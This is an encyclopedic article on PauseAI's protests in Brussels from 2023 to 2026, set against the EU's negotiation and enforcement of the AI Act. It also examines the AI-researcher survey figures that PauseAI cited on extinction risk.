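# PauseAI's protests in Brussels, 2023 to 2025

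## PauseAI and the EU rules on AI

PauseAI is a volunteer movement that wants governments to halt the development of AI systems more powerful than existing ones until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, the head of a Dutch software company, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. That month it held its first public action, a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, where the European Union makes most of its laws. Its volunteers demonstrated in the city again in February 2026, outside the European Parliament. Between those two dates, the EU finished, adopted and began to apply the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence.

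### The movement and its demand

Meindertsma is a database engineer. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he co-founded Argu, an online platform for involving people in political decisions, and ran Ontola, a firm that builds software to give people more control over their data. He first worried about existential risk, the risk that a technology causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, when he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). By 2023 the worry had become hard to live with, and he told the magazine WIRED, "I cry every other day" (Meaker, 2023, *Safety First*). He put his job on hold, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and started the movement. About two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their largest systems for at least six months.

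In his view, research on making AI systems do what people intend advances more slowly than the systems' abilities, so each new generation widens the gap. He argues that a halt would give this research time to catch up. This argument assumes that safety research can make real progress without newer and stronger systems to study, which is open to dispute.

PauseAI's proposal of 9 October 2024 would ban training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, unless its safety could be guaranteed (PauseAI, 2024). A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The pause has no end date. PauseAI accepts that controlling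 such powerful systems may be impossible, in which case it wants nobody ever to train them. In the February 2025 version, PauseAI (2025) dropped GPT-4 from the headline demand and asked for "a temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems".

PauseAI directs its demand at governments because it does not expect companies to hold back alone. A company that stops training for long loses ground to those that continue, and a country that stops its own companies loses ground to other countries. Each might prefer that everyone stop and still have a reason to continue. PauseAI therefore wants a treaty signed by all UN member states, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would have to approve large training runs before they begin and new models before their release. To catch secret runs, governments would track specialised chips, monitor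 energy use, inspect data centres and encourage whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks this is feasible because few firms make the chips. It concedes that falling training costs would weaken these controls, so it also proposes limits on publishing new training methods and on improving computer hardware.

PauseAI also urges individual countries to act immediately, above all the United States, where nearly all the leading AI companies are based. By that reasoning, Brussels is a secondary target. The EU can set conditions for entry to a market of some 450 million people and argue for a treaty, but it cannot order a company in California to stop training AI models.

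### How the EU makes a law

Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. Voters directly elect the members of the European Parliament (MEPs), while ministers from the member states' governments sit in the Council. Parliament and the Council can each amend the proposal, which becomes law only when both adopt the same text. In Parliament, committees draft a position and the full assembly, the plenary, votes on it. In the Council, one government holds the presidency for six months and leads the negotiations, within limits that the member states' ambassadors set.

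Negotiators for Parliament and the Council work out a common text with the Commission in a closed negotiation called a trilogue. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note by the Spanish presidency dated 24 November 2023, illustrates how the Council's side works. Spain listed twelve open topics for the next session, told the other governments where it thought they would have to concede to Parliament, and asked them in numbered questions how far they could compromise. It sought a revised mandate based on their answers. The note was marked LIMITE, which restricts circulation. Outsiders had no seat in the talks and no official access to such papers during the negotiations, but they could still approach the national ministries that instructed the ambassadors, or the MEPs on Parliament's team.

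Parliament had settled its position in two votes. Its committees for the internal market and for civil liberties adopted a draft by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, of May 2023. The plenary followed in June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. PauseAI protested at Microsoft's office between the two votes, on 23 May. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is the official calendar for the stages after the Act became law.

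| Date | Step | Who could still change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | MEPs and governments, by amendment |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position | MEPs; governments, by revising the Council's mandate |
| 11 May 2023 | Two committees adopt Parliament's draft position | All MEPs, in the plenary |
| 14 June 2023 | The plenary adopts the position; the first trilogue opens the same day | The negotiators, and the governments and MEPs behind them |
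| 18 July, 2–3 October and 24 October 2023 | Second, third and fourth trilogues | The same |
| 6–9 December 2023 | The fifth trilogue ends in a deal | Parliament and Council, in practice only by rejecting the whole |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | The Commission, by proposing amendments |
| Autumn 2024 to July 2025 | Experts draft the code of practice | The experts, in response to comments |
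| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose AI models begin | The Commission, by proposing amendments |
| November 2025 to July 2026 | The EU amends the Act | MEPs and governments again |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties on those models | The Commission, in how it applies them |

### The dispute over foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for foundation models, which are large models such as GPT-4 that can do many kinds of task and that other companies build products on. (The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models".) Parliament added such rules. Its text would have required providers to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to register their models in an EU database. Makers of generative models like GPT would also have had to publish summaries of the copyrighted data used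 in training.

By the autumn of 2023, Spain was seeking a compromise with stricter rules only for "high-impact" models. Several governments, including France and Germany, opposed even this, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. French and German resistance halted the talks at a meeting on 10 November, and Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out early. The two countries argued that the rules would hurt young European companies such as the French developer Mistral. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that when he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at 10% at best, though a few days later he put them at 50%.

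Italy then joined the other two. In a joint paper of 18 November, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* describes, the three governments argued that the law should deal with the uses of AI, because the risks lie in those uses and not in the technology itself. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" for the models through a code of conduct. Developers would publish technical data sheets covering intended uses and studies of bias, and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches.

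This division of labour is reasonable for many ordinary products. A model that drafts letters, for example, does little harm until someone uses it to decide on loans. It works less well when the fault is in the model itself, because every product that relies on the model inherits the fault, and the firms downstream can rarely inspect or repair it. It also does not address the case that worries PauseAI, in which a system escapes its developer's control, perhaps before anyone has put it to use.

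Parliament wanted the duties in the law. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led its team, had said on 15 November that leaving the matter to later implementing rules might unblock the talks but was not the outcome he wanted. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* explained that the Commission offered a text that kept the tiers but weakened the obligations. On 27 November, Spain still refused to go beyond codes of conduct. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that MEPs suggested sorting models by criteria that the EU could update as the technology changed. Campaign groups and companies also argued publicly for their own positions.

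These weeks probably gave outsiders who could reach a national government their best chance to influence the 2023 negotiation. The rules for foundation models were still undecided, and the outcome depended on a few governments. The ambassadors discussed the issue on 1 December. France held out for "regulated self-regulation", while other governments were somewhat more flexible, according to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*. All sides were under pressure to settle because voters would elect a new Parliament in June 2024, and a failure in December could have delayed the law considerably.

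The deal came after three days of talks. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), a press release of 9 December, describes two tiers of rules for foundation models. Every provider must meet transparency duties before putting a model on the market. A stricter regime covers "high-impact" models, which have abilities well above the average and can spread "systemic risk". This means large-scale harm, for example to public safety or society as a whole, that can spread through the many products relying on one model. According to a summary by EUbusiness, providers of high-impact models must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, ensure cybersecurity and report on energy efficiency.

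Parliament thus won binding duties, enforceable by fines. The code that France, Germany and Italy had wanted as a substitute for such duties became a way for companies to show that they comply with them.

Under Article 51 of the final Act, a model is presumed to belong in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. PauseAI's proposal of October 2024 uses the same figure, but PauseAI wants training above that threshold to stop unless someone can guarantee safety, while the Act lets it continue under supervision. When governments and MEPs fought over foundation models in November 2023, they were arguing about how closely to supervise development, and a halt was not part of the dispute.

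### From the text to enforcement

After Parliament and the Council formally adopted the Act in the first half of 2024, attention moved to the code of practice. The Act states the duties on general-purpose models in broad terms, and much of their practical meaning depends on the code. Independent experts wrote it in successive drafts, on which companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment. This gave outsiders a more direct way to take part than the trilogues had, though it favoured detailed proposals about testing and reporting. The code is voluntary, but following it creates a presumption that a provider meets its duties, according to the law firm Noerr's *2 August 2025 another milestone towards the full applicability*. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and it requires providers to assess dangers including the loss of human control over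 a model. This requirement is the closest the EU rules come to addressing PauseAI's central fear. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code and Meta did not, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025) notes that enforcement starts in August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

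In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems, which companies and authorities use in sensitive areas such as hiring or policing. It explained that the European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline, and that without technical standards companies would not know exactly how to comply. Critics had expected a political shift for some time. *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality* (Rodelli and Chander, 2025) described a Commission determined to deregulate in the name of competitiveness. Both explanations can be true, since the late standards gave a practical reason for a delay that also fit the push for deregulation. Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on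 artificial intelligence*, 2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, from August 2028. The Commission's power to enforce the obligations on general-purpose models still took effect on schedule.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order providers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office had 145 staff that summer, 38 of them in its AI safety team, Soares reported. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.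 In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaign organisations, two MEPs and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow such requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market, which suggests that enforcement was still at an early stage.

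高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that, at this stage, any person can file a complaint with the AI Office, and people who work with AI providers can report breaches through a confidential channel. Both routes suit someone who has evidence that a company has broken the rules. A company that meets its duties can train a more powerful model without breaking them, so the general halt PauseAI wants would take a new law or a treaty.

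## The protest at Microsoft's Brussels office, 23 May 2023

PauseAI was less than a month old when it called its volunteers to protest at Rue Montoyer 51, in the European Quarter of Brussels, at 11:45 on Tuesday 23 May 2023. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) called the address the Microsoft Innovation Center; it now calls it Microsoft's lobbying office. Volunteers could sign up on Discord, and PauseAI asked them to read a code of conduct. It expected the protest to end by 13:00.

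Five people protested outside Microsoft's Brussels office, on a working day, while the company held an event on AI inside. The count comes from Gian Volpicelli's report, *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, which Politico published the next day. PauseAI had roughly 140 members on Discord at the time. According to the Campaign for AI Safety, an allied group, one placard read "Build AI safely or don't build AI at all". The group told its supporters that PauseAI had "made headlines in Politico Pro" but did not mention that only five people had taken part.

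PauseAI had also arranged to meet an official from a European commissioner's cabinet (personal staff), but the meeting was postponed. For a group that wanted the EU to act, this was probably a bigger loss than a small turnout. Companies had much better access. In 2023, 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with industry, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, and the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all travelled to Europe to meet policy-makers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was touring Europe in the week of the protest. The Brussels Times' *Artificial intelligence poses 'extinction' threat to humanity, experts warn* reports that he discussed AI with President Macron in Paris.

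PauseAI lists Euronews and Politico as having covered the protest, but the Euronews article of 14 June profiles the group and its fears and doesn't describe what happened outside Microsoft. The article, *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (Khatsenkova, 2023), put the membership at nearly 300, about twice Politico's figure of three weeks earlier. The increase is weak evidence that the protest drew people in, because the two counts may not measure the same thing and because AI companies' own executives had also put extinction in the headlines by signing a public statement on 30 May.

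### Was it the first protest?

PauseAI calls the Brussels protest its "first public action", and Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) repeats the label. But PauseAI's own list of past protests includes two earlier ones, at Google DeepMind in London on 19–22 May and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

The earlier two protests were probably PauseAI's own, rather than other groups' events that it added to the list later. The list marks some events as "not officially PauseAI", including one at University College London on 24 May, but not these two. In its invitation to the London protest, PauseAI also introduced itself by name and suggested San Francisco or Brussels to readers who could not come. Volunteers in three cities were evidently planning protests for the same few days. Joep Meindertsma's own circle in the Netherlands may have organised its first protest in Brussels, which would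 explain how the label arose, but that protest was not the first under PauseAI's name.

### Why Microsoft

PauseAI called on governments, "and the EU, specifically", to organise a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until society was sufficiently prepared. It protested at Microsoft's office because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which PauseAI regarded as the builder of the most powerful models, and because Microsoft was racing Google and Anthropic. PauseAI believed that such a race pushes companies to focus on what their systems can do and to spend as little effort as possible on safety.

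The announcement also had a request for the company itself, which PauseAI thought was in a good position to "take responsibility and support a pause". This looks odd beside the press release, where PauseAI wrote that companies would not stop voluntarily. But supporting a pause is cheaper than pausing, because a halt imposed on everyone would not cost Microsoft its place relative to Google. (Microsoft would still have had $13 billion tied up in a firm that could no longer train its next model, so the request was hardly a small one.)

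PauseAI's London invitation quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that spring's open letter, who argued that well-meaning executives cannot defy their shareholders on their own but could all pause together if the public pressed the whole sector. If so, a protest at a company might work without any government. Meindertsma did not rely on this argument. "We can't just ask nicely for companies to stop their AI development," he told Khatsenkova. He wanted one government to call the summit and bring about a moratorium.

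Neither the announcement nor the press release mentioned the AI Act, although the European Parliament was then between its two votes on the law. PauseAI's leaflet gave readers a reason to worry and called for a summit, but it proposed no amendment for a sympathetic MEP to support.

### The argument of the press release

PauseAI issued the press release in Dutch and English. It began by claiming that half of AI researchers put the chance that superhuman AI brings about "the end of humanity" at 10% or more. PauseAI compared this to an aeroplane that half of its engineers gave a 10% chance of crashing, and asked readers whether they would get on. It named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, among those warning of the danger. It also quoted people with money or careers in the industry, including Altman and Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic.

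PauseAI next argued that AI was advancing faster than expected. According to a 2020 forecast, it wrote, AI would pass university entrance exams by 2050, but GPT-4 did so in March 2023. PauseAI said that GPT-4 could not yet hack effectively or write computer viruses, but that those abilities might be only a few innovations away. It argued that a pause would give governments time to legislate, researchers time to work on making AI do what people intend, and society time to adjust. It also cited the more than 27,000 signatures on the open letter and a survey in which over 60% of Americans favoured a pause.

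The rest was PauseAI's familiar argument that neither companies nor countries will stop before their rivals do, so governments must act together and need to meet at the summit to do so.

This last part is the strongest, at least as a diagnosis. If a pause is worth having, rivalry explains why nobody starts one. But a summit only brings governments together, and the rivalry that keeps each from pausing can also keep them from agreeing, or from honouring what they sign, a problem for which the press release offered no solution.

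The point about speed is harder to assess. If a forecast about exams can miss by 27 years, researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction may also be badly wrong, in either direction. One can still conclude that a technology nobody can predict calls for caution. Meindertsma went further, telling Euronews there was "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine within a couple of months. Nobody did, which doesn't prove that he was wrong about the chance, but the remark shows how little time he thought there was.

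### Half of AI researchers

The opening statistic almost certainly comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

It asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. About 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero.

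Forty-eight per cent is close enough to half, but "extremely bad", with extinction as an example, is a broader category than "the end of humanity". AI Impacts recognised this problem and put more explicit questions to random subsets of respondents. When asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", 149 people gave a median answer of 5%. Another 162 answered how likely human inability to control future AI systems was to cause the same outcomes, and their median was 10%. At least half of this second group therefore answered 10% or more, so their question matches PauseAI's sentence best.

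The two results are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, suggested that the results might differ simply because different people answered and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts also raised the possibility that a more specific story feels more likely than a general one. With 162 respondents, a share near one half has a sampling margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points. In May 2023, PauseAI could fairly have written that about half of the researchers who answered one survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Its version left out the survey and the low response rate, and narrowed the outcome.

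Five months after the protest, AI Impacts and its partners repeated the survey with six publication venues instead of two and got 2,778 responses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the two surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Question | 2022: respondents, median, share giving 10% or more | 2023: respondents, median, share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559; 5%; 48% | 2,704; 5%; 38% |
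| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 149; 5%; below half | 1,321; 5%; 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 162; 10%; at least half | 661; 10%; 51% |
| AI advances cause it within a hundred years | not asked | 655; 5%; 41% |

The larger survey thus supports PauseAI's "half" for one of four question wordings. On the question that everyone received, the share fell by ten points in a year when ChatGPT had made AI risk a topic of public discussion.

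Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the suspicion that the 2023 survey sample leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a fairly good reply. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines produced the same 5% median as everyone else. The median therefore did not result from worried researchers volunteering in large numbers. However, PauseAI's claim is about the share of respondents who answered 10% or more, and a modest bias could push that share from just under half to just over it without moving the median.

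Other groups have given lower figures. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of researchers from the same two conferences, in which the median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. They also cite a 2022 study in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who publish at machine learning conferences are skilled at building AI but not necessarily at forecasting its effects on the world.

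The aeroplane comparison still holds at 5%, or even 0.38%, because nobody would board a plane with those odds of crashing. It is weaker when it comes to expertise, since engineers have seen aircraft crash and can calculate why, while the researchers were guessing about machines that did not exist. The researchers also saw a large upside. In 2022 they gave an "extremely good" outcome an average probability of 24%, against 14% for an extremely bad one.

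The researchers' views on what to do are more awkward for PauseAI. In 2022, 69% thought society should give safety research more priority. But when Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, only 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower". Another 27% preferred the current speed, and 39% chose a faster one. The question did not offer a pause, so it is an imperfect test of support for one. Even so, many people who saw a real chance of catastrophe evidently did not want AI to slow down.

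Prominent individuals have since given estimates at or above PauseAI's threshold. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hinton estimates a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within the next decade. These are the opinions of people who speak publicly about the risk, and they do not show what half the field believes.

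### Microsoft's view of the risk

A week after the protest, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 30 May statement by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Next Web's *AI poses 'risk of extinction,' warn European tech luminaries* (2023) lists Scott among the signatories with Altman. Scott's public position on the seriousness of the danger was therefore not far from that of the five protesters.

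Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sounded more relaxed at a conference on AI and Europe's digital transformation that the company hosted in Brussels on 29 June (Microsoft, 2023). "We need safety brakes that will ensure that AI remains under human control," he told Euronews (Pitchers, *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*). If people did that well, he added, "we'll recognise that this is not an existential risk". He was answering a journalist's questions about AI and regulation rather than responding to PauseAI.

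Smith claimed that AI would not threaten humanity if people kept it under control, but the headline left out the condition. PauseAI could accept his claim without changing its position. He also shared part of its programme, as he wanted governments to come together on a short list of "eight or ten things" and expected a voluntary code of conduct for AI to become mandatory in time.

Smith and PauseAI disagreed about whether the brakes could be ready in time. "We can do that," Smith said, and proposed building them in several layers while development continued. PauseAI wanted development to stop until someone had shown that the brakes would work on a system more capable than its operators.

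## Later demonstrations, from the trilogues to the European Parliament

PauseAI's next confirmed demonstration in Brussels took place on 23 February 2026, two years and nine months after five people protested outside Microsoft's office. Before then, it announced a Brussels protest for February 2025, but no account of it is known. It planned another for December 2025, then postponed it. PauseAI timed most of its international protests to AI summits, and the EU's timetable for the AI Act seems to have had little influence on when or where it demonstrated.

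| Date | PauseAI's protests | Brussels | EU rules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2023 | Melbourne, London, The Hague | Not on PauseAI's list | First and second trilogues |
| 21 October 2023 | Six to eight countries | Not on PauseAI's list | Three days before the fourth trilogue |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Not on PauseAI's list | Dispute over foundation models |
| 13 May 2024 | Thirteen countries | Unknown | Text of the Act settled |
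| November 2024 | International | Unknown | Experts drafting the code of practice |
| 7–11 February 2025 | 18 places | Announced, unconfirmed | Experts still drafting the code |
| 11–13 December 2025 | Brussels | Announced, then postponed | Commission had just proposed amendments |
| 23 February 2026 | Brussels | Reported by PauseAI only | MEPs and governments working on the amendments |

### During the trilogues

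Between the first trilogue in June 2023 and the deal in December, PauseAI listed seven protests of its own, none of them in Brussels. On 16 June, two days after the talks opened, its volunteers protested in Melbourne, where Sam Altman was speaking. On 18 July, the day of the second trilogue, they protested outside the British foreign ministry in London to urge the UN Security Council to pause the largest training runs. In August they protested in The Hague.

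PauseAI's list of protests is fairly good evidence that none took place in Brussels in this period, because it includes even some that other people organised. PauseAI's index of its web pages, which runs to spring 2026, also lists pages for only two Brussels protests, in May 2023 and February 2026.

The international protest of 21 October took place three days before the fourth trilogue. PauseAI's announcement (2023) listed San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen, and its press release added Berlin and Jerusalem. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, posted the day before, gave a total of seven locations in six countries. The Hague was the closest location to Brussels.

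PauseAI complained that in the laws governments were then drafting, "not a single measure would actually prevent or delay superintelligent AI", and blamed politicians for meeting mostly with the heads of AI companies. This was true of the AI Act, since no party to the trilogues was proposing a halt, and it helps explain why PauseAI did not target the talks. But one of its October requests was relevant to them. PauseAI wanted regulation to apply before a model's training starts, whereas the December deal applied the transparency duties from when a company puts a model on the market. PauseAI was campaigning ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and it protested there on 1 November, nine days before French and German resistance halted the talks in Brussels. An allied group, Campaign for AI Safety (2023), was running billboards in London for the same summit.

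Another, simpler reason may have been that PauseAI had nobody nearby to organise a protest. It had no Belgian group until 2026, and its October announcement invited readers whose country was missing to get in touch on Discord.

### The protests of 2024

On 13 May 2024, PauseAI protested in thirteen countries to influence ministers before the following week's AI summit in Seoul. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, named six of the countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway) and reported about 20 protesters in London. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) counted 14 cities but named only New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo, all in countries on Gordon's list. The other seven countries remain unidentified, and Belgium could be one of them. An early draft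 of the announcement by PauseAI (2024) lists only San Francisco and Berlin, so it doesn't settle whether Belgium was included.

There is even less evidence for November 2024. PauseAI called an international protest around the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings together government bodies that study AI safety. A sign-up page exists for Victoria, Canada, but no full list of cities is known.

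If a few volunteers did gather in Brussels on either date, their demands would have concerned the meetings in Seoul or San Francisco. In May the protesters wanted an international AI safety agency, which PauseAI's full proposal also includes. By then it was too late to influence the text of the AI Act, but the code of practice was still open to comment in November.

### February 2025: an announcement without a report

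PauseAI planned to protest in Brussels again in February 2025, as part of protests it called around the world for 7 to 11 February. France was hosting the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists Brussels among 18 places, from New York and Melbourne to Kinshasa and N'Djaména. The list marks Zürich and Milan as still awaiting details but not Brussels, so someone had probably settled on a time and a place there. The time, place and turnout are not known today.

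Volunteers in other cities left more records. Berlin had its own sign-up page, *AI-Safety Protest Berlin*, and *2 PauseAI Copenhagen protest* (2025) advertised printed signs and a dinner paid for by the Danish group.

PauseAI's list of 18 protests does not confirm that the Brussels protest took place, because PauseAI drew it up before the event. PauseAI NYC's *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* gives the same total, with 17 protests besides New York's, but PauseAI NYC also wrote it beforehand. In a later account of its history, PauseAI says Kenya joined the protests that month, yet the list contains no Kenyan city. Plans therefore changed after PauseAI drew up the list, and Brussels could have dropped out.

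PauseAI's complaint was that the organisers in Paris had given safety very little time on an agenda covering public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. It asked the delegates to:

- work together on treaties and regulations against serious and existential risks, which would also rein in the companies racing to build more powerful systems;
- plan international bodies to enforce those treaties;
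- share and review good practice on what each country could contribute.

None of this concerned the code of practice, although it was still being drafted. A Brussels volunteer could have added a local demand, but PauseAI's common text contained nothing the drafters could use.

### How PauseCon came to Brussels

The demonstration of 2026 grew out of PauseCon, PauseAI's training conference for volunteers. About 60 people attended the first one, in London in June 2025. One volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, came away wanting to hold the next in Brussels, and he initiated and funded it, according to PauseAI UK (2026), the British group that ran the event for PauseAI Global. It was PauseAI's largest undertaking in Brussels.

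PauseAI (2025) announced in September 2025 that the conference would take place on 11–13 December. The organization was growing at the time, with over 600 members, chapters in 13 countries, and a new grant from the Future of Life Institute that allowed it to advertise four paid jobs.

PauseAI's sign-up page, *PauseCon Brussels 2025* (2025), listed the Muntpunt library in the city centre as the venue. Volunteers would learn community building, social media strategy and digital organising, hand out flyers in the city, and finish with "a large protest at the EU". PauseAI hoped the protest would be its biggest ever and would attract politicians and the press. The timing was poor for that purpose, because PauseAI's registration form had the conference ending at six in the evening on Saturday 13 December, when EU offices would probably have been closed.

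In November, PauseAI moved the event to 21–23 February 2026. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* (2025) gives two reasons: the December dates were too close to Christmas for several speakers and attendees, and the new dates secured Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. PauseAI offered to reimburse people for non-refundable tickets they had already bought. The new schedule also ended on a Monday, when MEPs could take part.

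PauseAI still called a protest for 13 December, but in Amsterdam. Its target was ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, the protesters wanted ASML to supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, with an independent Dutch regulator to check on them. This demand was more specific than any PauseAI had made in Brussels. Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who had led the French group, raised it again in Brussels in February.

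### The meeting inside Parliament

PauseCon opened with two days of workshops for about 80 people from fifteen countries. On the Monday, PauseAI held a public conference inside the European Parliament with the MEP Ondřej Kolář as co-host. Eight MEPs attended, along with aides and journalists, and the panellists came from four political families. These figures come from *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a funding appeal that the PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes published in mid-2026. PauseAI's own report, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, gives the fullest account of what people said.

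Russell told the MEPs that humanity was on course to lose control of AI. He said that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50% if companies succeed in building a superintelligence. Surveys by AI Impacts and its partners found medians of 5% or 10%, which do not support so high a figure for "most experts". The two are not strictly comparable, though, because Russell's figure is conditional on superintelligence being built and most of the survey questions were not.

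Fournes asked the MEPs to support a pause. He called the AI Act important but said that lawmakers had not had the existential risk from a race to superintelligence in mind when they wrote it. He also had to explain what the EU could do without the United States, whose representative Michael Kratsios had just rejected any global governance of AI at a summit in India. Fournes pointed to the Paris climate agreement and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In his view, if enough countries join a framework, even reluctant powers eventually join too, and the framework has to be ready when an American government changes its mind.

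These precedents help only a little. A country that cuts its emissions does some good even if others don't, and American companies follow the GDPR because they want European customers, but a pause could fail if a single developer carried on. Fournes' other argument was better. Training the most advanced systems depends on chips made with ASML's machines, which contain optics from the German firm Carl Zeiss, so Europe could slow AI development elsewhere by withholding equipment. ASML has already blocked some exports on national security grounds. But withholding new machines would not affect the chips already in data centres, and the decision would fall first to the Dutch government rather than the MEPs in the room.

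PauseAI quoted four of the eight MEPs. All four accepted that AI needs governing, and three spoke of serious danger, but none of the quotations is a call for a pause.

Kolář came closest to supporting a halt. He thanked Fournes for sharing his worries and warned that "something terrible might happen" if politicians did not regulate the pace of development, which could mean a halt or much milder conditions on companies.

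Saskia Bricmont said that political momentum was gathering towards a moratorium, but she did not promise to propose or vote for one. She also wanted to develop a framework with the heads of AI companies, because they had been sounding the alarm themselves. Da Rui and Fournes add that Bricmont agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. Elsewhere in the same appeal, they put it more strongly, writing of an MEP who "could not act without public support". The anecdote helps their case for funding, which rests on the idea that politicians need a visible movement behind them before they act. The February report does not include Bricmont's own words on the point.

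Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's team in the trilogues, called loss of control a real threat and said, "We need to deal with the risk." He also spoke about jobs. PauseAI's people give two accounts of what he said about the code of practice. According to PauseAI UK, he argued that the AI Act is more than a product regulation and that the code can be extended to internal deployment, meaning a company's in-house use of a model. According to da Rui and Fournes, the conference led him to suggest extending the code towards "conditional restrictions on development beyond capability thresholds".

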